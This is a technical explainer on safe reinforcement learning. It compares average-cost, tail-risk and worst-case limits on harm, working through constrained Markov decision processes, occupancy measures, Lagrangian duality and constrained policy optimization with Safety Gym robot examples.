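# Average, tail and worst-case limits on harm in safe reinforcement learning

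## What a safety cost is and how its outcomes vary

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Safe reinforcement learning adds a limit on the harm the agent causes. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines it as learning policies (rules for choosing actions) that earn a high expected total reward in problems where safety constraints or reasonable performance also matter during learning, after deployment or both.

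To limit harm, a designer needs a number that measures it and a rule about that number. The number is often simple, but the rule is harder to choose because the same policy can do no harm in one run and a great deal in the next.

### A robot, its reward and its cost

Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced Safety Gym, OpenAI's set of simulated robot tasks. In the task PointGoal1, a small robot on a flat floor uses one motor to turn and another to drive forwards and backwards. It has to reach a marked goal area, and each time it arrives, a new goal appears somewhere else. Circular patches on the floor represent hazards, which the robot can drive across. The simulator shuffles the layout before each 1,000-step run.

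The standard mathematical description of such a task is a Markov decision process. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, give its parts:

- a set of states (here the robot's position and speed, and where the goal and hazards lie);
- a set of actions;
- a reward function, which attaches a number to each step;
- a transition function $P(s'|s,a)$, the probability of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$;
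- a distribution over starting states.

"Markov" means the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Running the policy from start to finish produces an episode, written $\tau$.

The agent's usual aim is to maximise the expected discounted return,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

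where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward at step 500 has less than 1% of the weight of the same reward at the start.

The designer measures harm with a cost, a number kept separate from the reward. By default, Safety Gym sets $c_t = 1$ if the robot does something unsafe at step $t$, and $c_t = 0$ otherwise. The episode cost is the sum over the run, $C(\tau)=\sum_t c_t$, so an episode cost of 40 means the robot did something unsafe on 40 of its 1,000 steps. Ray and colleagues set the budget, the limit $d$ on the expected episode cost, at 25.

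This sum is undiscounted. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, point out that the algorithms they tested use discounted costs in training, while evaluation adds up undiscounted costs. An episode that is unsafe at every step has an undiscounted cost of 1,000, but a cost of only about 100 when discounted from the first step at $\gamma = 0.99$.

Adding up the cost of each step also loses the order of the steps. Twenty-five separate one-step contacts with a hazard have the same total as one unbroken stay of 25 steps. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, think this difference matters for severity, and propose a measure for training that takes into account how many unsafe steps occur in a row.

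### Why the episode cost is a distribution

The cost of an episode varies because the starting state, the policy's random choices and the random transitions differ from one episode to the next. In PointGoal1, the shuffled layout alone is enough to make the cost vary. Tetteh and Fleming removed the randomness from their trained policies, ran each for 100 episodes on fresh layouts and still found a wide spread in cost. One group of policies had an average episode cost of 19, within the budget of 25, but the average in the worst tenth of episodes was 139.

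Those policies were also poor at the task, with a return of 2.9, while the best of the others reached about 25. Across the nine pairings of algorithm and navigation task in the same evaluation, the worst tenth averaged between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget, but eight of the nine also exceeded the budget on average. The measurements are good evidence that costs vary widely on these tasks, but they include only one case where a policy met the budget on average but exceeded it in the worst tenth.

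A limit such as 25 applies to a single number, so someone has to choose which feature of the cost distribution to limit. The most common choice is the mean, and requiring $\mathbb{E}[C]\le d$ gives the constrained Markov decision process. *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (Wang and Chapman, 2021) lists several alternatives: a mix of mean and variance, the probability of a bad event, an expected utility, a quantile (the level that costs exceed only in a given share of cases) and the average cost above a quantile. The strictest choice is to limit the maximum cost.

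They argue that the right choice depends on the application, using the example of a city's stormwater network with automated valves. Let $Z$ be the volume the network will discharge into a combined sewer next month. An engineer might minimise either the probability that $Z$ exceeds some threshold or the average of $Z$ over the worst 1% of cases. These aims can favour different valve settings, because the probability doesn't depend on how far $Z$ exceeds the threshold.

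Eckel and colleagues write that rare severe events count the same as frequent mild ones under a limit on expected cost. In *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026) similarly argue that averaging masks rare but catastrophic failures. Both groups propose a replacement for the mean, so they have a reason to state the criticism strongly, but the arithmetic behind it is not in doubt.

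Rigter (2023), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, considers the mean sufficient for most applications, and notes that fluctuations between runs average out when a policy runs many times. This argument works where harm adds up across episodes and good episodes can offset a bad one, but it is much less persuasive for a self-driving car.

### Three meanings of "worst case"

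A worst case is always the worst of some range of possibilities, and papers that use the phrase do not agree on the range.

Even if the designer knows the exact probability of every layout and every wheel slip, some episodes will still go badly by chance. This randomness is called aleatoric uncertainty, and more data cannot reduce it. The worst case over chance is the highest cost of any episode the policy could produce, $\max_{\tau} C(\tau)$, however unlikely that episode is.

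García and Fernández illustrate the idea with a 1994 example from Heger, stated in terms of reward. One policy returns $311+2\gamma$ on average but can return as little as $44+2\gamma$. Another returns $310+2\gamma$ every time. A designer who maximizes the average would choose the first policy to gain one unit, while one who maximizes the worst outcome would choose the second. The cautious choice looks right here because it gives up so little average reward, but caution can sacrifice more in other settings. The survey also reports a 2003 test by Gaskett, in a simulated world with a cliff and random movement, where Heger's worst-case learning rule was pessimistic enough to do more harm than good. Heger also had a milder version, which ignores outcomes whose probability falls below a chosen level.

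**Error in the model of the world.** The robot may have learned in a simulator whose floor has more grip than the real one. The designer's probabilities are then wrong, and no amount of care in averaging over them will help. This is epistemic uncertainty, and data from the real floor would reduce it. A robust formulation starts from a set $\mathcal{P}$ of plausible transition models (the uncertainty set) and judges a policy by the worst of them:

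$$\max_{p\in\mathcal{P}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi,p}[C].$$

The maximum across models is still taken over expected costs. Rigter concludes that a policy that is robust in this sense guards against a wrong model but remains neutral towards chance. Its average cost could stay under 25 in every model in the set while some episodes in each model had very high costs.

Not all methods that vary the simulator train agents for the worst one. *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* (2023) distinguishes domain randomisation, which trains an agent across many altered simulators and maximises its average performance over them, from methods that focus on the worst simulator.

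An **adversary** chooses disturbances to do damage and can adapt them to the policy's weak points. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), a second agent learns to apply destabilising forces to a simulated robot while the robot learns to cope with them. The two play a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The corresponding measure of harm is $\max_{\sigma}\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\sigma}[C]$, where $\sigma$ is the adversary's strategy.

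An adversary may push the robot, alter its actions or falsify its sensor readings. *Bounded Robustness in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives* (2022) treats disturbed observations as a separate problem from attacks on actions. According to *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a policy that withstands random sensor noise can still fail on inputs that an algorithm has crafted to mislead it. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) reports that when an agent trains against an adversary, the adversary can learn faster than the agent, and its disturbances then become so aggressive that training becomes unstable.

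These ranges overlap in practice. The 2017 adversarial method treats modelling errors as extra forces on the robot, so its adversary also represents errors in the simulator. Control engineers often assume that a natural disturbance takes the most harmful value within fixed bounds. Wang and Chapman, who describe this practice, say it suits cases where the bounds are known with confidence and do not change over time, and where the resulting policy is not too cautious to use. *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) handles the sources of variation separately within one algorithm, using an adversary that picks the worst disturbance and a model that distinguishes random noise from uncertainty due to lack of data. To interpret a claim of worst-case safety, a reader therefore needs to know which quantities are allowed to take their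 worst values and which are still averaged.

### During training or afterwards

A limit on harm can apply to the finished policy or to everything the agent does while learning. Achiam and colleagues give the example of an industrial robot arm that learns to assemble a new product inside a factory. Before it has a good policy, it could damage itself or the plant, or injure people nearby. If all the learning happens in a simulator, early mistakes do no harm, so the limit needs to cover only the finished policy.

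Ray and colleagues expected more training to move into the real world, because things like human behaviour would be hard to simulate. OpenAI's announcement of their work, *Safety Gym* (2019), illustrated the aim with a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having to experience any.

Their benchmark measures the finished policy's safety by its average episode cost, and safety during training by the cost rate, which is the total cost of the training run divided by the number of steps. With 1,000-step episodes and a budget of 25, a cost rate of at most $25/1{,}000 = 0.025$ means that the average training episode stayed within budget. The simple wheeled and sliding robots trained for 10 million steps, so a run at exactly that rate still contains 250,000 unsafe steps.

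The cost rate is an average, so a run whose costs vary widely can have the same cost rate as a steady one, a weakness Ray and colleagues acknowledge. They also point out that an algorithm with neither a model of the world nor a store of past experience must keep encountering unsafe events to learn about them.

### Risk in the reward or in a separate cost

Many of the methods in García and Fernández's survey apply their risk measure to the return, for instance by penalising its variance or maximising its lowest possible value. This is reasonable when the reward already accounts for harm. The survey describes a helicopter competition in which a crash brought a large negative reward, so guarding against very low returns also guarded against crashes.

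When safety has a separate cost, the risk of a low return is different from the risk of a high cost. A robot that gets stuck in an empty corner has a very low return but an episode cost of zero, while one that drives through every hazard on its way to the goal may have an excellent return. Aversion to low returns would discourage getting stuck but not driving through hazards. For this reason, Ray and colleagues reject risk measures on a single reward, which mix up how well the agent performs with how safely it behaves.

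The designer could instead subtract a penalty for harm from the reward, but would have to guess its size. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. The designer cannot work out the correct penalty from the desired level of safety before training starts, but can at least state a budget in advance, such as 25 unsafe steps.

Someone still has to choose which events count towards a separate cost. In PointGoal1, the robot can hit a fragile vase without incurring any cost. Critics say that constraints only move the problem of specifying good behaviour from the reward function to the cost function. Ray and colleagues accept that cost functions can be wrong, but conjecture that they will transfer better between tasks. For example, a rule against hitting people applies whatever the robot is building.

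### Two policies with the same average

Two hypothetical policies for the robot show what we have to decide when we choose a measure. Episodes last 1,000 steps, each unsafe step adds 1 to the cost, and the budget is 25, with no discounting. Both policies are fully trained and earn the same reward, and the probabilities are known exactly.

Under Policy A, the robot touches the edge of a hazard for 25 of the 1,000 steps in every episode, so the cost is always 25. Under Policy B, the robot never touches a hazard in 97.5% of episodes, for a cost of 0, but stays in one for all 1,000 steps in the remaining 2.5%, for a cost of 1,000.

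$$\mathbb{E}[C_A] = 25, \qquad \mathbb{E}[C_B] = 0.975\times 0 + 0.025\times 1{,}000 = 25.$$

Both policies average 25, exactly the budget.

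## Constrained Markov decision processes: a limit on the average cost

Policies A and B both meet the budget on average, so a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) would allow either. If $c(s,a)$ is the cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$, the CMDP asks for the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi\ J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d.$$

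*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) credits the framework to Eitan Altman's 1999 work and describes it as the prevalent formalism in the field. A problem can have several costs, each with its own budget, but one cost is enough to show how the theory works.

### From policies to visits

Neither $J$ nor $J_C$ is linear in the policy. The probability of a path through the world is a product of the policy's choices along it, so a change of action in one state also changes how often the agent reaches every later state. Altman's theory avoids this difficulty by taking a different unknown, the occupancy measure:

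$$\rho(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\big[\Pr(s_0=s,a_0=a)+\gamma\Pr(s_1=s,a_1=a)+\gamma^2\Pr(s_2=s,a_2=a)+\cdots\big].$$

This is the discounted share of time that the agent spends in state $s$ taking action $a$. The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares add up to 1. Writing out the expected return step by step, and then collecting the terms for each state and action, gives

$$J(\pi)=\sum_{t}\gamma^t\sum_{s,a}\Pr(s_t=s,a_t=a)\,r(s,a)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\,r(s,a).$$

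Replacing $r$ with $c$ in the same steps gives $J_C$. Both quantities are linear in $\rho$, meaning that they are weighted sums of its entries, with weights that do not depend on the policy.

Not every table of shares is possible, because an agent can only be in a state if it started there or arrived from somewhere. If $\mu$ is the distribution of starting states, then for every state $s$

$$\sum_a\rho(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\mu(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s|s',a')\,\rho(s',a').$$

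*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post that works through the case of finitely many states and actions, explains that these equations are also sufficient. Any non-negative $\rho$ that satisfies them is the occupancy measure of the policy $\pi(a|s)=\rho(s,a)/\sum_{a'}\rho(s,a')$, with an arbitrary choice of action in states the agent never visits. This policy is stationary, which means that it looks only at the current state, though it may randomise. The CMDP therefore becomes a linear programme:

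$$\max_{\rho\ge 0}\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)r(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)c(s,a)\le d$$

together with the balance equation for each state. If the problem is small and the designer knows the transition probabilities, standard software can solve it. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ is easy to lose. Kushwaha and colleagues leave it out of their version, which at $\gamma=0.99$ would make the budget 100 times looser than intended.

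A policy whose actions can depend on everything earlier in the episode also has an occupancy measure that satisfies the same equations, so some stationary policy has the same expected reward and expected cost. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) states this result for much more general state spaces, including continuous ones. For episodes of fixed length without discounting, the argument still works if the state includes the step number and $\rho$ is the expected number of visits.

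### Why the best policy may have to randomise

Suppose that the robot makes one choice at the start of each episode. The safe option has reward 0 and cost 0. The risky option has reward 100, but the robot spends all 1,000 steps in a hazard, for a cost of 1,000. The budget is 25, with no discounting. The only unknown is the probability $p$ of the risky option, and the linear programme is

$$\max_{0\le p\le1}\ 100p\quad\text{subject to}\quad 1{,}000p\le 25.$$

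The optimal policy takes the risky option in 2.5% of episodes ($p=0.025$), for an expected reward of 2.5. Its cost distribution is identical to that of Policy B. A policy that never randomises either always plays safe, which earns no reward, or always takes the risk, which incurs a cost 40 times the budget.

Adding a milder option may not change the optimal policy. Suppose the robot can also make a careful crossing, with a reward of 2.4 and a cost of 25 every time. This fits the budget and never produces a bad episode. However, the risky option yields a reward of 0.1 per unit of cost, compared with 0.096 for the careful crossing, so the optimal policy still uses the risky option and gains 0.1 in expected reward.

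An optimal policy doesn't need to randomise much. *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) proves that with $M$ constraints, some optimal stationary policy uses at most $M$ more actions than a policy that never randomises. In the finite case, this is because a linear programme with an optimum has one at a corner of its feasible region, where there are no more non-zero variables than constraints (not counting the non-negativity constraints). With one balance equation per visited state and one budget, the policy at such a corner can use a second action in at most one state. The paper also shows that another optimal policy stops randomising after some step, while a stationary one may randomise for ever.

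Some designers would rather not randomise. According to the 2020 post, randomising is hard to justify in an application such as autonomous driving, where someone may have to explain why a vehicle acted as it did. But the best deterministic policy can be far worse than the best randomised one, and even checking whether any deterministic policy satisfies the constraints is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

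The optimal policy also depends on where episodes start. In the post's example, an agent in the left-hand state can stay there or move right. Moving earns reward but loses a point on a second measure, whose average must not fall below zero. An agent that starts in the right-hand state gains a point on both measures. If 60% of episodes start on the left, the best policy stays there one time in three. If 75% do, it stays two times in three. The best policy in the left-hand state therefore depends on how often episodes start on the right, because the points gained in those episodes offset the harm from moving.

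Bellman's principle of optimality, a basic rule of planning, says that the rest of an optimal plan must be optimal from whatever state the agent has reached. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) reports that when limits are placed on expected frequencies, the only optimal policy can violate this principle, and that limits on each individual path do not have this drawback.

### The multiplier as a price

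The Lagrangian turns the constraint into a charge of $\lambda\ge0$ for each unit of cost above the budget:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J(\pi)-\lambda\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big).$$

For any policy within budget, the bracket is zero or negative, so $L(\pi,\lambda)\ge J(\pi)$. The dual function $g(\lambda)=\max_\pi L(\pi,\lambda)$ is therefore at least the best reward achievable within budget. The dual problem is to find the $\lambda$ that minimizes this upper bound, and any remaining difference between the minimized bound and the best reward within budget is the duality gap.

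For a fixed $\lambda$, maximising $L$ is an ordinary Markov decision process with reward $r-\lambda c$, because the expectations add. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) gives this as a reason the formulation is popular, and notes that it requires the same discount factor for reward and cost.

With just the safe and risky options, the Lagrangian is

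$$L=100p-\lambda(1{,}000p-25)=25\lambda+p\,(100-1{,}000\lambda).$$

If $\lambda$ is below 0.1, the maximum is at $p=1$ and $g(\lambda)=100-975\lambda$, which falls as $\lambda$ rises. If $\lambda$ is above 0.1, the maximum is at $p=0$ and $g(\lambda)=25\lambda$, which rises with $\lambda$. So $g$ is lowest at $\lambda=0.1$, where it equals 2.5. This is also the best achievable reward, so there is no duality gap. The multiplier 0.1 is also the rate at which the best expected reward rises with the budget, so raising the budget from 25 to 26 would raise that reward by 0.1.

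Randomisation closes the duality gap. If the designer allowed only the two deterministic policies, the dual value would still be 2.5, but the best policy within budget would earn 0.

In a finite problem with an optimal solution, the absence of a gap is a standard fact about linear programmes. Altman, in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, an article he revised in 1997, had already shown that the gap is zero for undiscounted total costs under suitable conditions. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove it for discounted problems with continuous states and actions. Their theorem has three conditions:

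- the reward and cost functions are bounded;
- at least one policy satisfies every constraint with room to spare (Slater's condition);
- the maximisation covers all randomised policies, not just those that a particular neural network can represent.

The proof first shows that the best achievable reward is a concave function of the budget. The set of occupancy measures is convex, so a weighted average of the occupancy measures of the optimal policies for two budgets belongs to some policy. Reward and cost are linear in the occupancy measure, so that policy's reward and cost are the same weighted averages of the original two. The best reward at an intermediate budget is therefore at least as high as the straight line between the best rewards at the two budgets. This concavity, together with Slater's condition, rules out a duality gap.

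A budget of zero fails Slater's condition because costs are never negative, so no policy can have an average cost below zero. The theorem therefore does not cover a requirement of zero harm.

For policies with a limited number of parameters, Paternain and colleagues bound the loss by a quantity proportional to $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, where $\varepsilon$ measures how closely the parametrised policies can imitate an arbitrary one. At $\gamma=0.99$, the bound multiplies this imitation error by 100. They acknowledge that commonly used networks cannot imitate every policy, because they usually output only the mean of a distribution over actions, and sometimes its variance.

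They tested the theory on a small grid with a short route over an unsafe bridge and a longer route over a safe one. When they solved the inner maximisation exactly, the gap vanished. When they used one approximate learning step instead, the gap shrank more slowly. When they made the policy very coarse, the agent could not learn to reach the goal.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) concludes from the theorem that constrained reinforcement learning is no harder than the ordinary kind, apart from the relatively simple step of finding the multipliers. This is right about the optimal value, but the right multipliers may not be enough to identify the optimal policy. At $\lambda=0.1$ the risky option is worth $100-0.1\times1{,}000=0$ after the penalty, the same as the safe one. Every value of $p$ then maximises the Lagrangian, including $p=1$, where the average cost is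 40 times the budget. The 2020 post makes the same objection in general terms and infers that no single combined reward can simply replace the constraint. Training methods that adjust $\lambda$ as they learn have to deal with this problem.

The theorem also depends on a single model of the world. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which uncertainty about the transition probabilities creates a duality gap, and removing the uncertainty closes it.

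### Different episodes from the same visits

An occupancy measure records how often each action happens in each state, but not which actions happen together in the same episode. For example, suppose the robot has only one state and chooses between a clean step and an unsafe step 1,000 times per episode. A clean step has cost 0 and an unsafe step has cost 1. The table compares three ways of making 2.5% of the steps unsafe.

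| Policy | How the robot chooses | Episode cost | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | Picks 25 of the 1,000 steps at random in advance | Always 25 | 0 |
| Independent draws | Takes an unsafe step with probability 2.5%, afresh each time | Near 25; above 50 in fewer than 1 in 10,000 episodes | 4.9 |
| Policy B | Makes one draw at the start: all steps unsafe with probability 2.5%, otherwise none | 0 or 1,000 | 156 |

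All three policies have exactly a 2.5% chance of taking an unsafe action at any given step. They therefore have the same occupancy measure, whatever the discount factor, and the same expected cost. The linear programme contains no other information about a policy, so no cost function or budget for these two actions could admit one of the three and exclude another.

Such pairs also occur outside this toy world. In *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs*, Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum study when the occupancy measure of a randomised stationary policy is a weighted average of the measures of simpler policies. Here the independent draws have the same occupancy measure as a mixture that gives "always clean" weight 0.975 and "always unsafe" weight 0.025. Policy B implements this mixture by picking one of the two policies at the start and following it throughout.

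*Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) says that two policies with the same occupancy measure must be the same policy. This is true of stationary policies, at least in the states they visit. Policies A and B have the same occupancy measure but can still differ because both depend on something the robot remembers from the start of the episode.

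The problem also affects policies that look only at the current state, as many trained policies do. Two such stationary policies can have the same expected cost but different occupancy measures. Suppose a robot can take either of two corridors. The first crosses the edge of a hazard and always incurs a cost of 25. The second has no cost unless the robot slips on its first step, which has a 2.5% chance of happening and leaves it stuck in a hazard for the full 1,000 steps. Each corridor corresponds to a deterministic, stationary policy, and both have an expected cost of 25. If the second has a slightly higher reward, it is the better policy under the CMDP.

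A designer who wants to control the tail can still use occupancy measures, but only after adding information to the state. *Risk Aversion in Finite Markov Decision Processes Using Total Cost Criteria* (2016) does this for the average value at risk, another name for CVaR. The new problem is not a single linear programme, so the method fixes one variable at a series of values and solves a linear programme for each.

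### What the budget does guarantee

A limit on the mean still restricts how often very bad episodes can happen, provided that costs are never negative. For any threshold $k>0$, the episode cost $C$ is at least $k$ in every episode that reaches the threshold and at least 0 in all others. Taking expectations gives Markov's inequality:

$$k\Pr(C\ge k)\le\mathbb{E}[C]\le d,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Pr(C\ge k)\le\frac{d}{k}.$$

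With a budget of 25, the probability of a cost of 1,000 or more is at most $25/1{,}000=2.5\%$. Policy B has exactly this probability, so the mean alone can't give a stricter bound. The guarantee is weaker at lower thresholds. Up to a quarter of episodes could cost 100 or more, up to half could cost 50 or more, and all of them could cost 25.

The budget is a better guide to the total over many episodes, where, as Rigter noted, fluctuations average out. In 10,000 independent runs of Policy B, the expected number of unsafe steps is 250,000, the same as for Policy A, and the actual total is usually within about 6% of that. But all of Policy B's harm comes from around 250 disastrous runs, and the chance of at least one disaster in the first 100 runs is 92%.

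Markov's inequality also applies only to the quantity in the constraint. If the budget limits discounted cost, the inequality limits the probability of a high discounted cost, but a policy with a low discounted cost can still take many unsafe steps. If a robot is safe for the first 500 steps of every episode and unsafe for the remaining 500, its discounted cost at $\gamma=0.99$ is only about 0.65, which would satisfy even a budget of 2.5, a tenth of the original. The limit on probability also holds only if the trained policy meets its budget, and most of the policies in Tetteh and Fleming's tests did not.

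### When expected cost is the probability of failure

In one important case the mean tells the designer everything. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, consider systems with error states, such as a chemical plant that explodes if its pressure rises too far. They define risk as the probability of ever entering an error state, and they set up the cost so that an episode which ends in an error has a cost of exactly 1, while every other episode has a cost of 0. Then

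$$\mathbb{E}[C]=1\cdot\Pr(\text{failure})+0\cdot\Pr(\text{no failure})=\Pr(\text{failure}).$$

If the cost is 1 when an episode ends in failure and 0 otherwise, a budget of 0.01 means that at most 1% of episodes may end in failure. Two policies with the same mean cost then have the same cost distribution, including the tail. This is the best defence of average-cost constraints, and it covers many of the cases that people worry about most, where one accident ends the run.

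Geibel and Wysotzki applied the idea to a feed tank whose level and chemical concentrations had to stay within set ranges. Leaving a range does not destroy a tank, so they ended the episode artificially at the first violation. They also imposed the limit separately on each starting state of interest, so that safe starting states could not offset dangerous ones. In a six-by-six grid where the agent moved in an unintended direction 21% of the time, they allowed a failure probability of up to 13%. The policy with the highest value exceeded this limit from two starting states, though its average value was only slightly higher than that of the policy with the lowest risk (0.46 compared with 0.442).

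The equality fails if costs can repeat within an episode. If the cost counts unsafe steps, the probability of at least one unsafe step is still no greater than the undiscounted mean cost (the union bound), so a budget of 0.01 would keep that probability to 1% or less. A budget of 25 doesn't limit it at all, since no probability exceeds 1. The robot has at least one unsafe step in every episode under Policy A but in only 2.5% of episodes under Policy B, so a designer who cared only about that probability would choose B. The mean is also hard to interpret when failures differ in severity. If a scratch costs 1 and a crash costs 100, the mean no longer shows how likely either of them is.

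Discounting breaks the equality in the other direction. A failure at step $T$ has a discounted cost of $\gamma^T$ instead of 1, so the discounted mean never exceeds the true risk and may be much smaller. A policy that is certain to fail at step 500 has a discounted cost of about 0.0066 at $\gamma=0.99$, and passes a 1% limit. *Interpreting Primal-Dual Algorithms for Constrained Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) treats a discounted constraint as a statement about behaviour up to an "effective horizon". A horizon that includes 95% of the total discount weight is 299 steps long at $\gamma=0.99$, less than a third of a Safety Gym episode.

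Removing the discount from the cost alone creates a mismatch, because the linear programme requires reward and cost to have the same discount factor. Geibel and Wysotzki warn that their learning algorithm may oscillate when the factors differ. One remedy they suggest is to learn with a discounted risk but use the true risk to set the weight on the reward. In their grid, this produced the same policy as learning with the true risk. In the tank problem, where episodes have a maximum length, they avoided the mismatch by leaving both reward and cost undiscounted.

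Even where the equality holds, an agent that learns from experience must estimate the probability of failure. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) argues that learning Geibel and Wysotzki's risk function requires repeated visits to error states, such as car collisions and helicopter crashes. Rarer failures require more experience. If 1 in 1,000 episodes ends in failure, an agent needs about 10,000 episodes to see ten failures.

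## Constrained policy optimization and Lagrangian training

The linear programme for a CMDP needs an entry for every state and action, along with the transition probabilities. A Safety Gym robot has continuous states, and the agent does not know the probabilities, so researchers use a neural network as the policy. The network's weights $\theta$ determine the probability of each action. The agent improves them in small steps, using episodes from its current policy.

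Constrained policy optimization (CPO) and Lagrangian methods both try to keep the average cost within a limit during training. CPO, which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, calculates at each update how far the policy can move without exceeding the limit. Lagrangian methods subtract a weighted cost from the agent's reward, raising the weight when recent episodes were over the limit and lowering it when they were under.

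### Predicting the cost of a policy before it runs

An agent can measure the average cost of its current policy $\pi$ by running it. Running a slightly different policy $\pi'$ to measure its cost might be unsafe, so CPO predicts that cost from episodes already collected with $\pi$.

The prediction relies on the cost advantage $A_C^\pi(s,a)$. This is the extra discounted cost to expect if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then returns to $\pi$, compared with following $\pi$ throughout. Adding up the advantages of the new policy's actions gives the exact difference in cost:

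$$J_C(\pi')-J_C(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_{\pi'},\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A_C^\pi(s,a)\big],$$

where $\rho_{\pi'}(s)$ is the discounted share of time that the new policy spends in state $s$ (its occupancy measure, summed over actions).

The agent does not know $\rho_{\pi'}$, because the new policy has not run. CPO uses the old policy's share $\rho_\pi$ in its place, which causes an error. Achiam and colleagues show that the error is small if the two policies choose similar actions. Let $D_{TV}(s)$ be half the sum of the absolute differences between their action probabilities in state $s$. The total difference between the two sets of visits is then at most

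$$\sum_s|\rho_{\pi'}(s)-\rho_\pi(s)|\le\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_\pi}[D_{TV}(s)].$$

Each misjudged visit changes the prediction by at most $\varepsilon=\max_s|\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi'}[A_C^\pi(s,a)]|$, the largest average advantage in any state. Multiplying the two, and including the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ from the exact formula, gives

$$J_C(\pi')\le J_C(\pi)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_\pi,\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A_C^\pi(s,a)\big]+\frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_\pi}[D_{TV}(s)].$$

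The first two terms on the right are the surrogate cost. The agent can estimate it from old episodes by reweighting each action by how much more or less likely the new policy is to choose it than the old policy. The last term is the margin for error. The same argument gives a lower bound on the new policy's reward.

An update that kept the whole right-hand side below $d$ would never exceed the budget, provided the first policy was within it. But the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ is 10,000 at $\gamma=0.99$, so such an update could only take tiny steps. CPO therefore drops the last term and limits the change in the policy directly. It requires the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new policies, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, to be at most $\delta$. The policies that meet this limit form the trust region. At update $k$, CPO solves

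$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi}\big[A^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi}\big[A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]\le d,\quad \bar D_{KL}(\pi\|\pi_k)\le\delta,$$

where $A^{\pi_k}$ is the corresponding advantage for reward.

### How CPO calculates an update

This problem is still too hard to solve exactly for a network with thousands of weights. For a small change in the weights, $x=\theta-\theta_k$, CPO treats reward and cost as linear and the KL divergence as quadratic:

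$$\max_x\ g^\top x\quad\text{subject to}\quad c+b^\top x\le0,\quad \tfrac12x^\top Hx\le\delta.$$

Here $g$ and $b$ are the gradients of reward and cost, $c=J_C(\pi_k)-d$ is the amount by which the current policy's cost exceeds the budget $d$, and the matrix $H$ describes how quickly the action probabilities change with the weights.

Geometrically, the trust region is an ellipsoid around the current weights, and the budget is a flat boundary with an allowed side. If the whole ellipsoid is on the allowed side, the budget has no effect on the step. If the boundary cuts through the ellipsoid, the solution has the form

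$$x=\frac1\eta H^{-1}(g-\lambda b).$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ again sets how heavily cost counts against reward, and $\eta$ scales the step to fit the trust region. With a single budget, a formula gives both numbers. CPO calculates them from scratch at every update. Inverting $H$ would be too slow for a large network, so CPO approximates $H^{-1}g$ and $H^{-1}b$ with the iterative conjugate gradient method.

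Sometimes an earlier error has taken the policy so far over budget that the whole ellipsoid is on the forbidden side. CPO then takes a recovery step,

$$x=-\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^\top H^{-1}b}}\;H^{-1}b,$$

which ignores reward and reduces the predicted cost as much as the trust region allows.

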